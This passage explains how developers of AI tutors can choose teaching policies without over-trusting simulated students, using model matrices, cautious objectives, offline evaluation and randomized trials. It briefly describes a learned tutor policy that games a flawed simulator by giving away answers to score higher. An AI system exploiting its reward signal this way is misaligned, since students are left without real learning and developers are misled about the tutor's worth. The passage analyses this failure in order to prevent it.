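A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the second policy, which would be worse than the existing one if students resembled B or C. The third policy improves on the existing one in every column, so it is the better candidate for a trial. The developer doesn't need to know which model is right to make this comparison. Doroudi and colleagues used the fractions tutor to show how a developer could use a matrix to spot a policy that might not help, and a concept-learning task to show how a developer could find one that might.

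The matrix can't reveal an error that all its models share. If none of them simulates boredom, for instance, a policy that bores students may look good in every column. Simulated students built on the same language model or the same records are likely to share many errors.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging. In the earlier example of 100 equally good policies, averaging four simulators with independent errors would reduce the winner's apparent advantage from 2.5 to 1.25. If half the variance of each simulator's error is common to all of them, the advantage would fall only to about 2.0, and adding more simulators would not bring it below 1.8.

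### Cautious objectives

Training can also penalize policies for which the simulator is unreliable. Suppose u(π) is an upper limit on the simulator's error for each policy. The developers choose the policy with the highest value of:

> Ĵ(π) − u(π)

By the same argument as before, the chosen policy is at most 2u(π) worse than any other policy π. Large errors about strange policies no longer weaken the guarantee, as long as u is large enough to cover them. If the simulator is accurate to within one point for the existing tutor, the new tutor is at most two points worse.

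In the example of the tutor that gives away answers, if u were 1 for hints and 30 for giving away answers, the simulated score would fall from 61 to 60 for hints and from 75 to 45 for giving away answers. The developers would then choose hints.

Finding u is difficult. Developers might make it larger for policies that differ more from the teaching in their records, but they can't detect an error larger than they allowed for. A cautious objective will also rule out unfamiliar methods that would have worked.

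Chang and colleagues stopped training early, a rough precaution that limited how far the policy could adapt to the simulated students. They also compressed the scores to make those from simulated conversations more like those from real ones. This changes the size of the difference between two conversations' scores, but not which conversation scores higher.

### Measuring real progress

Testing students and teaching until they succeed, as Devidze and colleagues recommend, also keeps a tutor from stopping too early. But the test can't show whether another tutor would have taught the same thing faster, or whether the student will forget it later. It also has to measure the right skill, because a student who has just seen the answer may pass without understanding it.

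Records of real students can replace the simulator for some policies. If past students received activities at random, developers can estimate how well a new policy would work from the results of students whose activities happened to match its choices. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations* (2015) used recorded data to compare policies for an educational game. In a test of the best policies on 2,000 students, the learned policy improved reward, a measure of achievement in the game, by 32 percent.

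Testing a new tutoring policy on existing records avoids relying on a model of how students learn, but the records have to contain the choices the policy would make. With four activities to choose from at each of five steps, a randomly chosen sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the policy, so 10,000 such records would contain about ten matches. The records would almost never contain an exact match for a tutor that writes its own explanations.

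### Trials on students

Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thorough randomized trials with real students before any wide release of an AI tutor. A trial doesn't depend on a simulator, so it can detect failures that every learner model misses. But it detects only effects on the outcomes it measures and in the kinds of students who take part. Chang and colleagues could compare conversation scores but had too little exercise data to draw conclusions about learning.

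Trials also need many students. A simple trial needs about 700 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations at the usual significance level. Testing 100 policies this way would take about 70,000 students, plus a comparison group, so developers still need simulators or past records to choose which policies to test.

The selection effect can return at this stage. With 700 students in each group, the measured difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.05 standard deviations. If developers tested 100 equally good policies, the winner would look about 0.09 standard deviations better than average by chance. Retesting only the winner on new students would give an estimate without this bias.
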